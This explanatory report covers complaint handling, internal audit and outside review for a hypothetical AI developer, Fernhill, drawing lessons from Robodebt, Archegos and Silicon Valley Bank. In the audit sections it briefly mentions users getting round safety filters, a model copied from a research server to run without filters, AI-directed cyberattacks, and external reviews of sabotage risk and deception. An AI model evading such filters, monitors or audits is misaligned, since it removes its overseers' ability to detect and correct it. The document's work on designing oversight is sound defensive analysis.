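People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many of them won. In a speech titled *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) reported that the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning averaging and about 114 accepting it between 2016 and 2022. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful. The department recalculated a debt whenever the tribunal told it to, but went on averaging everyone else's income. Between people in the same position, who had to pay could therefore depend on who had the confidence to appeal.

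The department justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. If it considered the law unsettled, it could have appealed for a clearer ruling, but it never did. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 an official recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of seeing the pattern.

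Few people inside government were looking for a pattern either. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key 2017 ruling, and that a branch of 40 could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That would have been about 325 decisions per person, on top of the branch's other work. But nobody needed to read them all, because a spreadsheet with one column for the reason the tribunal set aside each debt would have shown the problem within months.

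The outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first sent new in-house advice that supported averaging, but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said the scheme had since changed. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited that report against their critics.

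By July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The departments looked into individual deaths, but the commission found that those inquiries did not lead to a systemic review. The scheme ended only after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

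Better complaint handling alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. The government had announced savings of A$1.7 billion from a package of measures, mostly from this scheme, and the officials who received the warnings were under pressure to deliver those savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, including the former head of Human Services.

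Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and the new one must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. Kyrou would like to think that the new rules would have exposed the problem by March 2017. That is plausible, since secrecy caused much of the harm, but a department can still disagree with a published decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that in October 2024 Social Services publicly announced it would review another group of debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than a tribunal ruling from that August.

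The same report recommends that agencies give senior executives quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns their decisions and on trends in the cases. The bank in Singapore could do this with loan appeals and also act on the figures. If it reverses ten refusals in a quarter because the summaries misrepresented seasonal income, the head of lending should fix the summaries and recheck the refusals of seasonal businesses that never appealed. If the head of lending disagrees, they should explain why to the risk committee. The Royal Commission's rule for draft legal advice would also suit draft risk reviews. Under that rule, somebody must either finalise the document within three months or record why not.

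### What complaint figures miss

The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because people can complain only about what they notice. A man who takes ibuprofen on the assistant's advice and ends up in hospital may blame the drug rather than the advice. Others, like the tenant turned down over a false summary, may not know that AI was involved, so deployers should tell people when AI has contributed to a decision about them. Fernhill can also have experts check random conversations on high-risk subjects such as medicines, whether or not anyone has complained.

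Some groups also complain less than others. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 older users and 200 younger ones, and one in 500 of the older users reports it, compared with one in 100 of the younger. Fernhill receives two reports from each group and could easily conclude that the fault affects them equally, although it affects five times as many older people. Robodebt's designers made unequal reporting worse by deliberately leaving the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online, although many recipients could not manage an online system. To find unreported problems, a company can survey a random sample of users and keep in touch with the charities and advisers it consulted before launch, who hear from people who would never fill in a form.

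Managers can also reduce complaints without reducing harm, by hiding the report button or making the form longer, so no product manager's bonus should depend on keeping complaints low. A sudden rise in complaints after Fernhill makes reporting easier is usually a good sign.

Organised campaigns, by contrast, inflate the figures. If 3,000 people send Fernhill the same message about how the assistant describes a politician, the day's total rises from 4,000 to 7,000 and the five reports about warfarin are even harder to find. Fernhill should group the 3,000 messages as one complaint with one owner, so that the other reports keep their place in the queue. It should still judge that complaint on its merits, because campaigners can be right. The Australian Council of Social Service was campaigning when it wrote to the minister in December 2016, and it was right about averaging, although the government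 took almost three years to give way.

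## Setting up internal audit and outside review

A complaints process can fail even when its figures look excellent, and the managers who run it may be the last to find out. An internal auditor, who does not run the process, can discover the failure and report it to the board.

### One audit from start to finish

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) allows 80 working days (16 weeks for one auditor) for an audit of how a developer responds to incidents.

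At Fernhill, the auditor begins by writing down the scope. The audit will cover reports of serious harm received between July and December, from the day each arrived to the day the second line closed it, but not complaints about prices. The auditor also chooses the standards for the audit, in this case Fernhill's own deadlines of 24 hours to stop a harm and two weeks to fix its cause. The support manager may comment on the scope but cannot narrow it.

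Auditors next gather evidence, distinguishing a control's design (whether it would work if everyone followed it) from its operation (whether people do follow it). To check the design, the auditor reads the procedures and asks a support worker to take one report through every step. To check the operation, the auditor draws 60 closed reports at random and compares each with the test results and the dates. If 5% of all closed reports have a serious fault, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 does (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

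Sampling the log cannot reveal reports that were never entered in it, so the auditor also takes 20 letters from the legal department's post and 20 news stories about the assistant and looks for each one in the log.

Suppose the log is complete and staff met the deadlines, but 21 of the 60 files no longer contain the conversation that caused the harm. Fernhill deletes conversations after 30 days. Many users took three weeks to complain, and the two weeks that engineers had for the repair ran past the deletion date. Gomez and colleagues use a similar fault in their sample report, which sets out each finding in about this form:

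| Part of the finding | What the auditor and managers write |
|---|---|
| Finding | In 21 of 60 serious cases, Fernhill deleted the conversation before engineers had finished looking for the cause |
| Rating | Medium |
| Consequence | Engineers fixed the symptom without confirming the cause, so the fault may return |
| Recommendation | Keep a conversation for 90 days once staff flag it as serious |
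| Management's reply | Agreed, subject to a privacy review. Due 31 March |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |

The head of infrastructure sees a draft and can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides the rating. The privacy review is reasonable, because keeping conversations longer makes a leak worse, and the same manager owns that risk. A manager can also reject a recommendation and accept the risk, in which case the board's audit committee should see the finding, the refusal and the reason.

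In April the auditor follows up by checking whether the conversations from 20 new serious cases, all more than 30 days old, still exist. This is better evidence than a screenshot of the new setting, which would show only that someone had changed it. If the fault still affected 35% of cases, the chance of finding all 20 conversations intact would be about one in 5,000 (0.65²⁰). The auditor should not write the new deletion rule, because they would then be checking their own work the following year.

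### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the governance of both. One risk, for example, is that Fernhill's assistant gives someone working instructions for a weapon. At the model level, an auditor checks whether the evaluators' tests would reveal this ability and whether the filters block the instructions. At the system level, the auditor checks whether monitoring would detect a user trying to get them and whether staff could cut that user off. At the governance level, the auditor checks who approved the release and whether they had seen the test results.

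Model audits are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their results also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round the filters. The results of system audits stay current for longer, and auditors with ordinary IT experience can do much of the work. These audits can show whether Fernhill would notice an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest, since they consist mainly of interviews and reading, and decision procedures change slowly.

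A company can have good governance documents and still have bad engineering. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but its staff had not fixed known weaknesses, which attackers then exploited. An auditor who read only these documents might have missed the problem.

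An audit's findings can also be correct for the model it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error" and describes several ways it happens. A company's public assistant may be tightly controlled while a research version with wider permissions runs inside the company. Engineers may relax a filter the week after the audit. Strong protection for customers' accounts is of little use if a thief can copy the model from a research server and run it without any filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also examine computing hardware. If Fernhill cannot explain how it used a tenth of its computing power last quarter, it may have carried out a training run that nobody has assessed.

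The auditor can choose areas to audit by tracing each risk from cause to harm and listing the controls Fernhill relies on to stop it. For weapons instructions, these are the capability test, the filter, the monitoring, the incident response and the release decision. Incident response matters for nearly every risk on Fernhill's list, so a single audit of it is useful for many risks. The auditor ranks the areas by how much risk remains after the controls, and the audit committee approves the plan. In the first year, I would follow one serious risk through all three levels before auditing more widely.

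### Who does the work

A company can employ its own auditors, outsource all of the work to another firm, or combine the two. In-house auditors learn how the company works in practice, can track fixes over months, and can review confidential information without it leaving the company. But outsiders may suspect them of favouring their employer, and few people know both auditing and AI.

An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods and experience of other companies. But it has to learn how Fernhill works, and Fernhill has to share secrets with it. The firm may also hope to sell Fernhill other services, which gives it a reason to be lenient. US bank regulators address one such conflict of interest by barring a bank's external auditor, who checks its accounts, from also doing its internal audit, according to Federal Reserve guidance.

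Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive, the head of internal audit, work inside the company and bring in specialists. The head of audit keeps the plan, knows which questions earlier audits left open, and checks on repairs after the specialists leave. Fernhill can hire a security expert for one audit and a biologist for the next without employing either all year. The head of audit can also inspect the most sensitive material alone and give the specialists only what they need. The main drawback is the need for coordination, because a finding shared by two organisations can go unpursued. Having the head of audit sign every report solves most of that problem.

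A company can change who does its internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Whoever does the work, the head of audit needs protection from the executives whose departments they examine. Under the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), which covers the UK and Ireland, the chair of the audit committee appoints and removes the head of audit, sets their objectives and recommends their pay. Once the head of audit has been in the job for seven years, the committee should discuss every year whether they are still independent. A company that outsources its internal audit remains accountable for it. The Code also bars auditors from relying exclusively on the second line's work, so Fernhill's auditor cannot accept the evaluators' results just because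 the evaluators seem competent.

Auditors with AI experience may be getting easier to recruit. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. But much of that experience probably comes from companies that use AI, and checking who may use a chatbot does little to prepare an auditor to judge a weapons test. Fernhill could instead train one of its own evaluators as an auditor, provided that person does not audit their old team's work for about a year.

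### A schedule for 30 areas

Suppose Fernhill's list contains 30 areas. By the usual practice that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors visit high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Taking the middle of each range gives this schedule:

| Risk | Areas | Interval | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 12 months | 8 |
| Moderate | 12 | 18 months | 8 |
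| Low | 10 | 30 months | 4 |
| Total | 30 | | 20 |

Twenty audits at 16 auditor-weeks each take 320 auditor-weeks. An auditor works about 46 weeks a year after holidays, so Fernhill needs about seven auditors (320 ÷ 46). This is a minimum because it leaves no time for planning, training or follow-up. Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days, rather than 80, for auditing capability tests or filters. If all eight yearly audits took that long, Fernhill would need nearly eight auditors.

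Fernhill has one auditor, who could finish about three audits a year and would need more than ten years to audit all 30 areas. If the board will pay for only three auditors, they can cover the eight high-risk areas each year and little else. The head of audit should then tell the board in writing that nobody is auditing the other 22.

The audit plan needs revising more than once a year. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model were still closely directing the work. In November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. By that winter, the risk could have been ranked too low in an audit plan written in the summer. A quarterly revision takes the head of audit a few days, which is much less time than an audit of the wrong thing would waste.

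Even yearly audits are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. If an auditor checks the release tests in January and the evaluators start cutting one of them short in February, three releases could go out before an auditor looks again.

Quick reviews can narrow this gap. They take six to eight weeks and cover a limited question, such as whether the evaluators ran every agreed test on the new version and whether the chief executive saw the results. Since 110 days is nearly 16 weeks, the auditors can report before the next release. Two people spending seven weeks on each of three releases would use 42 auditor-weeks a year, so Fernhill would need almost one more auditor. The conclusions would be narrower than a full audit's, but Fernhill would have them in time to act.

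Continuous checks are faster still. Every night, a program could compare the model and filters in use with the versions the evaluators tested, so if an engineer loosened a filter on Tuesday, the auditor would know on Wednesday. These checks work best for facts that a computer can compare, such as version numbers, access rights and missing log entries. They don't show whether the evaluators' test was any good, and somebody has to audit the program itself.

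More auditing is not always better, because each audit takes up the time of the people being audited. Fernhill's ten evaluators would face several audits a year. Gomez and colleagues would audit more than once a year only in areas that have had a serious incident or that change unusually fast.

### What auditors may see

Under the Chartered IIA's Code, internal auditors have a right of access to all the records, data, people and property they need. This access is harder to grant at an AI developer than at a company that only has to keep its prices secret. The developer also holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and each additional person with access to them increases the risk of a leak.

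Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds, a classification they take from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*:

| Kind | Examples | What an auditor cannot judge without it | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible | Ordinary company systems |
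| Procedural | Test methods, filter designs | Whether a control would work if people followed it | Restricted documents |
| Operational | Incident files, interviews | Whether people follow it | Private interviews, files with users' names removed |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, raw test results | Whether the technology performs as staff report | A secure room, for a limited time |

In a secure or "clean" room, the auditor works on a computer that has no connection to outside networks and cannot copy anything out. The system records the session. Only auditors with technical skills need to enter, and the others can work from policies and meeting minutes.

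An auditor can answer many questions about a model's weights without having a copy of them. To find out whether a former employee could still steal the model, the auditor needs the list of people with access and the list of current staff. To check a capability test, the auditor needs to run the model but does not need a copy of it. OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research temporary access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, with a cap on the number of requests. For another OpenAI model, METR reviewed only the method of a safety test and still produced recommendations.

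Managers who can read the recordings of auditors' sessions will know which files interest the auditor. To prevent this, Fernhill could let its security team see only alerts about attempted copying, and keep the full record with the audit committee.

The company will sometimes refuse the auditor access, sometimes with good reason. The auditor should then give only *limited assurance*, a weaker conclusion than the *reasonable assurance* that a normal audit aims for, and say what was missing. For example, "We found no fault in the filter" means much less if the auditor saw only a description of the filter, so directors need to know what the auditor examined.

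### The case for internal audit and its limits

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued for internal audit when the leading developers still appeared to have none. The argument starts with weaknesses in how they assess risk. Developers may not test for some dangerous abilities, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the people running the tests often want to release the model. An auditor can ask how the company chose its tests and whether it followed its own safety policy when doing so was expensive.

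Schuett also expects internal audit to give directors a more accurate picture, because the auditor can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimates. Schuett cites OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and directors reportedly believed that he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett admits that it's hard to tell whether an internal auditor would have changed anything, but the directors would at least have had another source to consult before dismissing him.

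The third benefit is that employees have someone safe to contact if their managers hide bad results. An auditor is outside those managers' control but still bound by the company's confidentiality. Internal auditors don't usually play this role, and it would suit Fernhill only if the auditor can protect the engineer's identity while investigating.

Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. Schuett also notes that how well audits work depends on the individuals involved, and that auditors, like second-line staff, may lack the skill to judge a capability test.

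Capture is a more serious problem, because directors may not notice it. Senior managers can influence auditors informally, for example by praising the "constructive" ones or making the others wait for documents. A captured audit function may be worse than none, since directors who receive reassuring reports stop asking questions. The audit committee can look for capture by comparing draft reports with final ones and by meeting the head of audit without executives present. If ratings regularly fall from high to medium between draft and final, the committee should ask who requested the changes.

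### What outside review adds

Outside reviewers do not work for Fernhill's managers, and customers and the public give more weight to their conclusions. Reviewers who work with several developers can also compare them. A reviewer who has seen five companies test whether their models give instructions for making weapons will notice if Fernhill's test is unusually easy, whereas Fernhill's own auditor may have nothing to compare it with.

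Their weakness is access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. Developers decided who got more, usually under confidential contracts, and had a good deal of influence over what the evaluators published. To make clear how much a given review is worth, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

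| Level | Length | Access | What reviewers might detect | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information | Honest errors about that system | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper model access, internal documents, interviews across departments | Honest errors in the company's wider practices | They expected so by mid-2026, with investment |
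| 3. High | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deception | Not yet |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full knowledge of systems, hardware and governance | Deliberate deception | Not yet |

They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples of level 1. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. This method can expose weak reasoning but offers little protection if a company lies.

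The other weakness is a lack of continuity. Fernhill ships 40 updates a year, about one every nine days, so it will ship three more during a four-week outside review. The bank in Singapore, which cannot send its own auditors into Fernhill, should therefore ask which version the reviewer examined and what has changed since. Fernhill's internal auditor can help by telling the reviewer which findings are still open, and by checking after the review that later versions keep the safeguards the reviewer relied on.

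Outside reviewers can also lack independence. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who depend on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts were fraudulent despite outside audits. Fernhill's contract should set a fee that does not depend on the conclusion, and let the reviewer choose the methods and report directly to the board. Fernhill may correct factual mistakes but should have no say over the conclusions. It should also publish what it paid and what the reviewer could not see. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations or would benefit from a market in audits. Their case for more auditing is still good, but someone else should decide how much auditing developers have to buy.

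Before hiring a reviewer, Fernhill has to decide which kind of review it wants. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a *compliance review*, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and its application are good enough. Fernhill's limit lets the assistant mishandle 1% of conversations with people in acute distress. A compliance reviewer would check that the tests were run honestly and that the chief executive's override expired after 21 days, as promised. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether 100 badly handled conversations a day is acceptable. A company with a very weak framework can easily pass a compliance review, so a headline such as "independent review finds full compliance" may mean little.

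By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had committed to compliance reviews. A sensible sequence for Fernhill is an adequacy review when it adopts or substantially changes its framework, then a compliance review each year.

### Government testing and legal requirements

Government institutes can also test models, and they don't depend on developers for fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. But they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and would prefer private auditors under public supervision. This would also keep any one institution from controlling all the oversight. But the supervisor must be strong enough to punish a careless auditor, and no such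 supervisor exists yet for AI.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but does not require them to hire an outside evaluator. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice accept a stricter rule, undertaking to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk alongside their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply. Fernhill's auditor should check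 whom the company approached, when, and on what terms.

California's Senate Bill 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that involved none would have to say so, which may embarrass some companies into involving them.

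Rules on government access can change within months, so before each major release Fernhill's lawyers should find out which governments expect access to the model and how long their tests will take. An institute that gets the model three days before launch can do little more than try a few obvious attacks.

### When bank supervisors rely on internal auditors

Outside checks are less valuable if they depend on internal ones, as a recent change in US banking shows. When Federal Reserve examiners find a serious weakness in a bank, they issue a formal notice requiring the bank to fix it. Examiners used to test the fix themselves before closing the matter, even if the bank's internal auditors had already tested it. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop repeating the auditors' tests unless the bank's internal audit was rated unsatisfactory.

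*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised that instruction in April. Examiners should now assess the internal auditors' check of a repair and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. They may run their own tests if the bank has no internal audit function, if that function is ineffective, or if it has not checked the repair. The new wording is better because examiners have to look at the particular piece of work, not just the department's rating. But examiners are also told not to test whether a repair lasts. If it fails later, they can issue a new notice.

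One argument for the change is that supervisors were slow to close findings. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's internal watchdog, criticised them in July for taking several months after banks had submitted evidence that they had fixed the problems. However, it attributed the delays mainly to staff waiting for the next annual review that compared several banks, and supervisors could have ended that wait while keeping their own tests.

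Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports the opposing worry. As the three main US bank regulators narrow their work and cut staff, both regulators and risk professionals fear that supervision will depend too heavily on internal auditors, and that business units will put more pressure on those auditors. The fear is reasonable, because an auditor's approval can now help the bank get rid of a regulatory notice, which gives managers more reason to want it. An auditor who resists them can also no longer argue that the examiner will find the fault anyway.

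Suppose a bank's auditors wrongly approve five of every 100 repairs. If examiners run their own tests and catch three of the five, two faulty repairs get through. If the examiners only read the auditors' paperwork and catch one, four get through, twice as many, even though the auditors make the same number of mistakes.

AI regulators and outside reviewers will also be tempted to rely on internal audit, because reading an auditor's report takes less work than running a new test. They can rely on it more safely if they repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. If they repeat one test in ten, an auditor who wrongly approves seven repairs has about an even chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%). The Federal Reserve's examiners now have little room to repeat an auditor's work at a bank whose internal audit looks satisfactory, even though a captured auditor would be hardest to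 spot there.

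## Whether the model caught failures in banks and other companies

There is little evidence that the three lines model as a whole reduces risk, but supervisors who rely on a bank's internal auditors are assuming that it works. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. Power, Ashby and Palermo had written in 2013 that the model's effectiveness was "not based on any clear evidence". Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, called the model "untested", although regulators had been recommending it for years.

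Nobody has shown that the model is ineffective either. Its effect is hard to study because no regulator would let researchers close the risk departments of randomly chosen banks, and few banks operate without the model and could serve as a comparison.

Banks that say they use the model may not all mean the same thing by it. *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, a study in the Journal of Operational Risk, found no common understanding of the model and reported that the first line was itself divided into lines "1a" and "1b". Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. Some said that first-line staff did not really think of themselves as the first line. A study comparing companies with and without the model would therefore partly be comparing what companies call their arrangements.

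The closest thing to a test of the model that Schuett found is a study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022), which measured financial performance instead of risk. Among the 500 largest companies in Denmark, those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to do better financially. But successful companies can also afford more risk staff, so their success may have led to the practices.

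### Studies of single lines

The evidence on the model's separate parts is better. The best-known study of the second line is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by Ellul and Yerramilli. They scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses.

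The scores date from before the crisis, so the losses cannot have influenced them. But the study cannot fully separate the risk officer's effect from that of the directors who made the appointment. Cautious directors might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and their bank would then have done well in the crisis even if the risk officer had never changed a decision.

Carcello and co-authors (2020) surveyed 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared business units that internal auditors had visited with units in the same company that they had not. Managers of the audited units reported a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company is a good design because they share the same directors and much the same culture. However, the study relied on managers' own perceptions of risk, and managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not anything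 has changed. Auditors also tend to visit the riskiest units first, and a unit that has had an unusually bad year will often improve without any help.

Other studies that Schuett cites found that internal audit strengthens a company's controls and helps to prevent and identify fraud. These findings are plausible, but fraud figures are hard to interpret. If auditors find ten frauds at one company and two at another, the first company may have better auditors or more fraud.

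### Who detects fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is the largest regular source of figures on fraud detection. The association's members described 2,402 cases, in 143 countries and territories, in which people stole from or otherwise defrauded their employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%.

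Internal audit's share is low even though about 80% of these employers had an internal audit department when the fraud took place. Even if all its discoveries came from those employers, internal auditors were the first to detect only about 19% of the frauds there (15 ÷ 80).

Dyck, Morse and Zingales reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of fraud in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators. Investors, external auditors and the securities regulator had a more obvious responsibility to detect fraud, but played a smaller part than one might expect.

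In the ACFE data, employees sent 55% of tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so a reporting line that only staff can use would miss many tips from customers and suppliers. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months before detection, compared with 23 months for frauds by owners and executives. This supports giving staff a channel to the board that does not pass through management.

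It is much harder to say how much a reporting channel reduces losses. Employers with a formal channel had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and detected the fraud after 11 months instead of 17. But in the same data, losses were also half as large at employers with a code of conduct, at $100,000 compared with $200,000. A code is unlikely to have that effect by itself. Employers that write one probably also keep better accounts, and the same may be true of those that set up hotlines.

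Tips from employees were about 20% more common where employers trained staff to recognise fraud, a difference that would still be worth having but is much smaller than ACFE claims. ACFE says that employees were more than twice as likely to send a tip if their employer offered this training, because 71% of the employees who sent tips worked for such an employer. But 67% of all the employers in the study offered the training, so about two-thirds of the tips would have come from their employees even if training made no difference. Allowing for this gives the 20% figure ((71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) = 1.2).

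Fraud is also an imperfect guide to AI failures. A fraud has a culprit, and often a colleague or supplier who notices something odd and knows it is wrong. When an AI assistant gives bad advice about warfarin, there may be nobody who knows it is wrong, because the engineers did not intend it and the user believes the answer. For faults like that, tips are likely to be less useful and deliberate testing more useful. Tips should work better when somebody inside the company knows about the problem, for instance that a manager left failed tests out of a report.

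The figures also understate what auditors do. They leave out frauds that never happened because an employee expected an audit. Someone also has to investigate tips, and in 45% of the cases the employer alerted internal audit after the discovery.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion because one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, sets out what staff in each line knew. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK regulator, fined two of the bank's subsidiaries £87 million. According to its *Final Notice* (2023), the subsidiaries used the three lines model, and the second line could veto a credit risk it found unacceptable.

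Archegos bet on share prices through contracts called swaps. The bank paid Archegos when a share rose, Archegos paid the bank when it fell, and the bank covered itself by buying the share or making an offsetting trade. Archegos also left a deposit, known as margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut this deposit from an average of 20% of a position's value to 7.5%, after Archegos argued that a competitor charged less. If Archegos defaulted on a $100 million position and the share price fell 20% before the bank could sell, the new deposit would cover $7.5 million of the $20 million fall and the bank would lose the other $12.5 million, whereas the old deposit would have covered all of it.

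The first line had its own risk team, which set the deposits. When the team's head died in 2020, the bank gave the job to a sales and marketing executive who had covered Archegos for several years and remained its main contact. Traders left credit risk entirely to this team. Both co-heads of the business said afterwards that they were not responsible for the US swaps.

In the second line, the credit risk department set two main limits. One was on "potential exposure", an estimate of the most the bank could lose in a default, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. The other was on the loss in a severe market fall. Archegos exceeded both for most of the year before it collapsed:

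| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was over ten times its $20 million limit | The trading business told the credit risk department that it was comfortable with the deposits |
| July 2020 | The estimated loss in a severe fall was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | The two departments discussed higher deposits but did not introduce the new system |
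| September 2020 | Archegos was still over both limits | The bank measured it against a milder fall, and it still exceeded the limit |
| Late September 2020 | A new committee on risky clients discussed Archegos | The committee set no deadline |
| January to February 2021 | The credit risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating | The bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | The committee heard that the swaps came to about $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's | It decided to ask for $250 million if talks on a new deposit system stalled, but the bank never collected it |
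| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos had still not agreed to the new system | The bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its positions |

The contract required the bank to pay out those gains, but it also let the bank demand a larger deposit at three days' notice. The bank never used that right. Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

Some second-line staff did their job. The analyst who covered Archegos warned a supervisor that the first line's risk team had lost the people who would push back and that a salesperson was running it. In February 2021 the second-line risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The trading business replied that this would be "pretty much asking them to move their business", and settled for $500 million, most of which Archegos already had at the bank. Senior risk managers accepted this, and had themselves argued for a higher limit to protect the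 relationship. The bank's eventual loss was more than 340 times the $16 million in revenue that Archegos had brought in during 2020.

The third line had already found several of the faults. In March 2020 another hedge fund, Malachite, had defaulted and cost the bank $214 million. The directors demanded an investigation, and internal audit reported that staff had paid too little attention to breached limits, that deposits did not adjust as positions changed, and that standard stress tests missed the risks of unusual clients. All three problems recurred with Archegos. But when the bank looked for similar clients, it searched the department that had dealt with Malachite and left out swaps like Archegos's because they were less complex. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that a later internal audit found that managers had marked some of the fixes as complete too early and that others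 did not work well.

Credit Suisse's report concludes that the bank did not lack an adequate "architecture of risk controls and processes", and blames the loss on people who failed to act. This understates the flaws in the architecture. The credit risk department had to ask the trading business to run special stress tests for it, and risk committees received figures that were four to six weeks old. The committee on risky clients had to refer a case upwards only if its members disagreed, so a weak response that everyone supported went no further. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March. Directors commissioned the report, and it suits them that it describes a problem that never reached them. But they had asked for the Malachite review and received updates on the repairs.

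### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with $212 billion in assets. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money. The bank put most of these deposits into long-term securities such as bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, the main federal supervisor of the bank's parent company, published a review of the failure in April 2023.

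The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by changing a model to assume that customers would keep their deposits in the bank for longer. This lowered the measured risk because longer-lasting deposits are a better match for long-term bonds, but the bank still owned the same bonds. Managers also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

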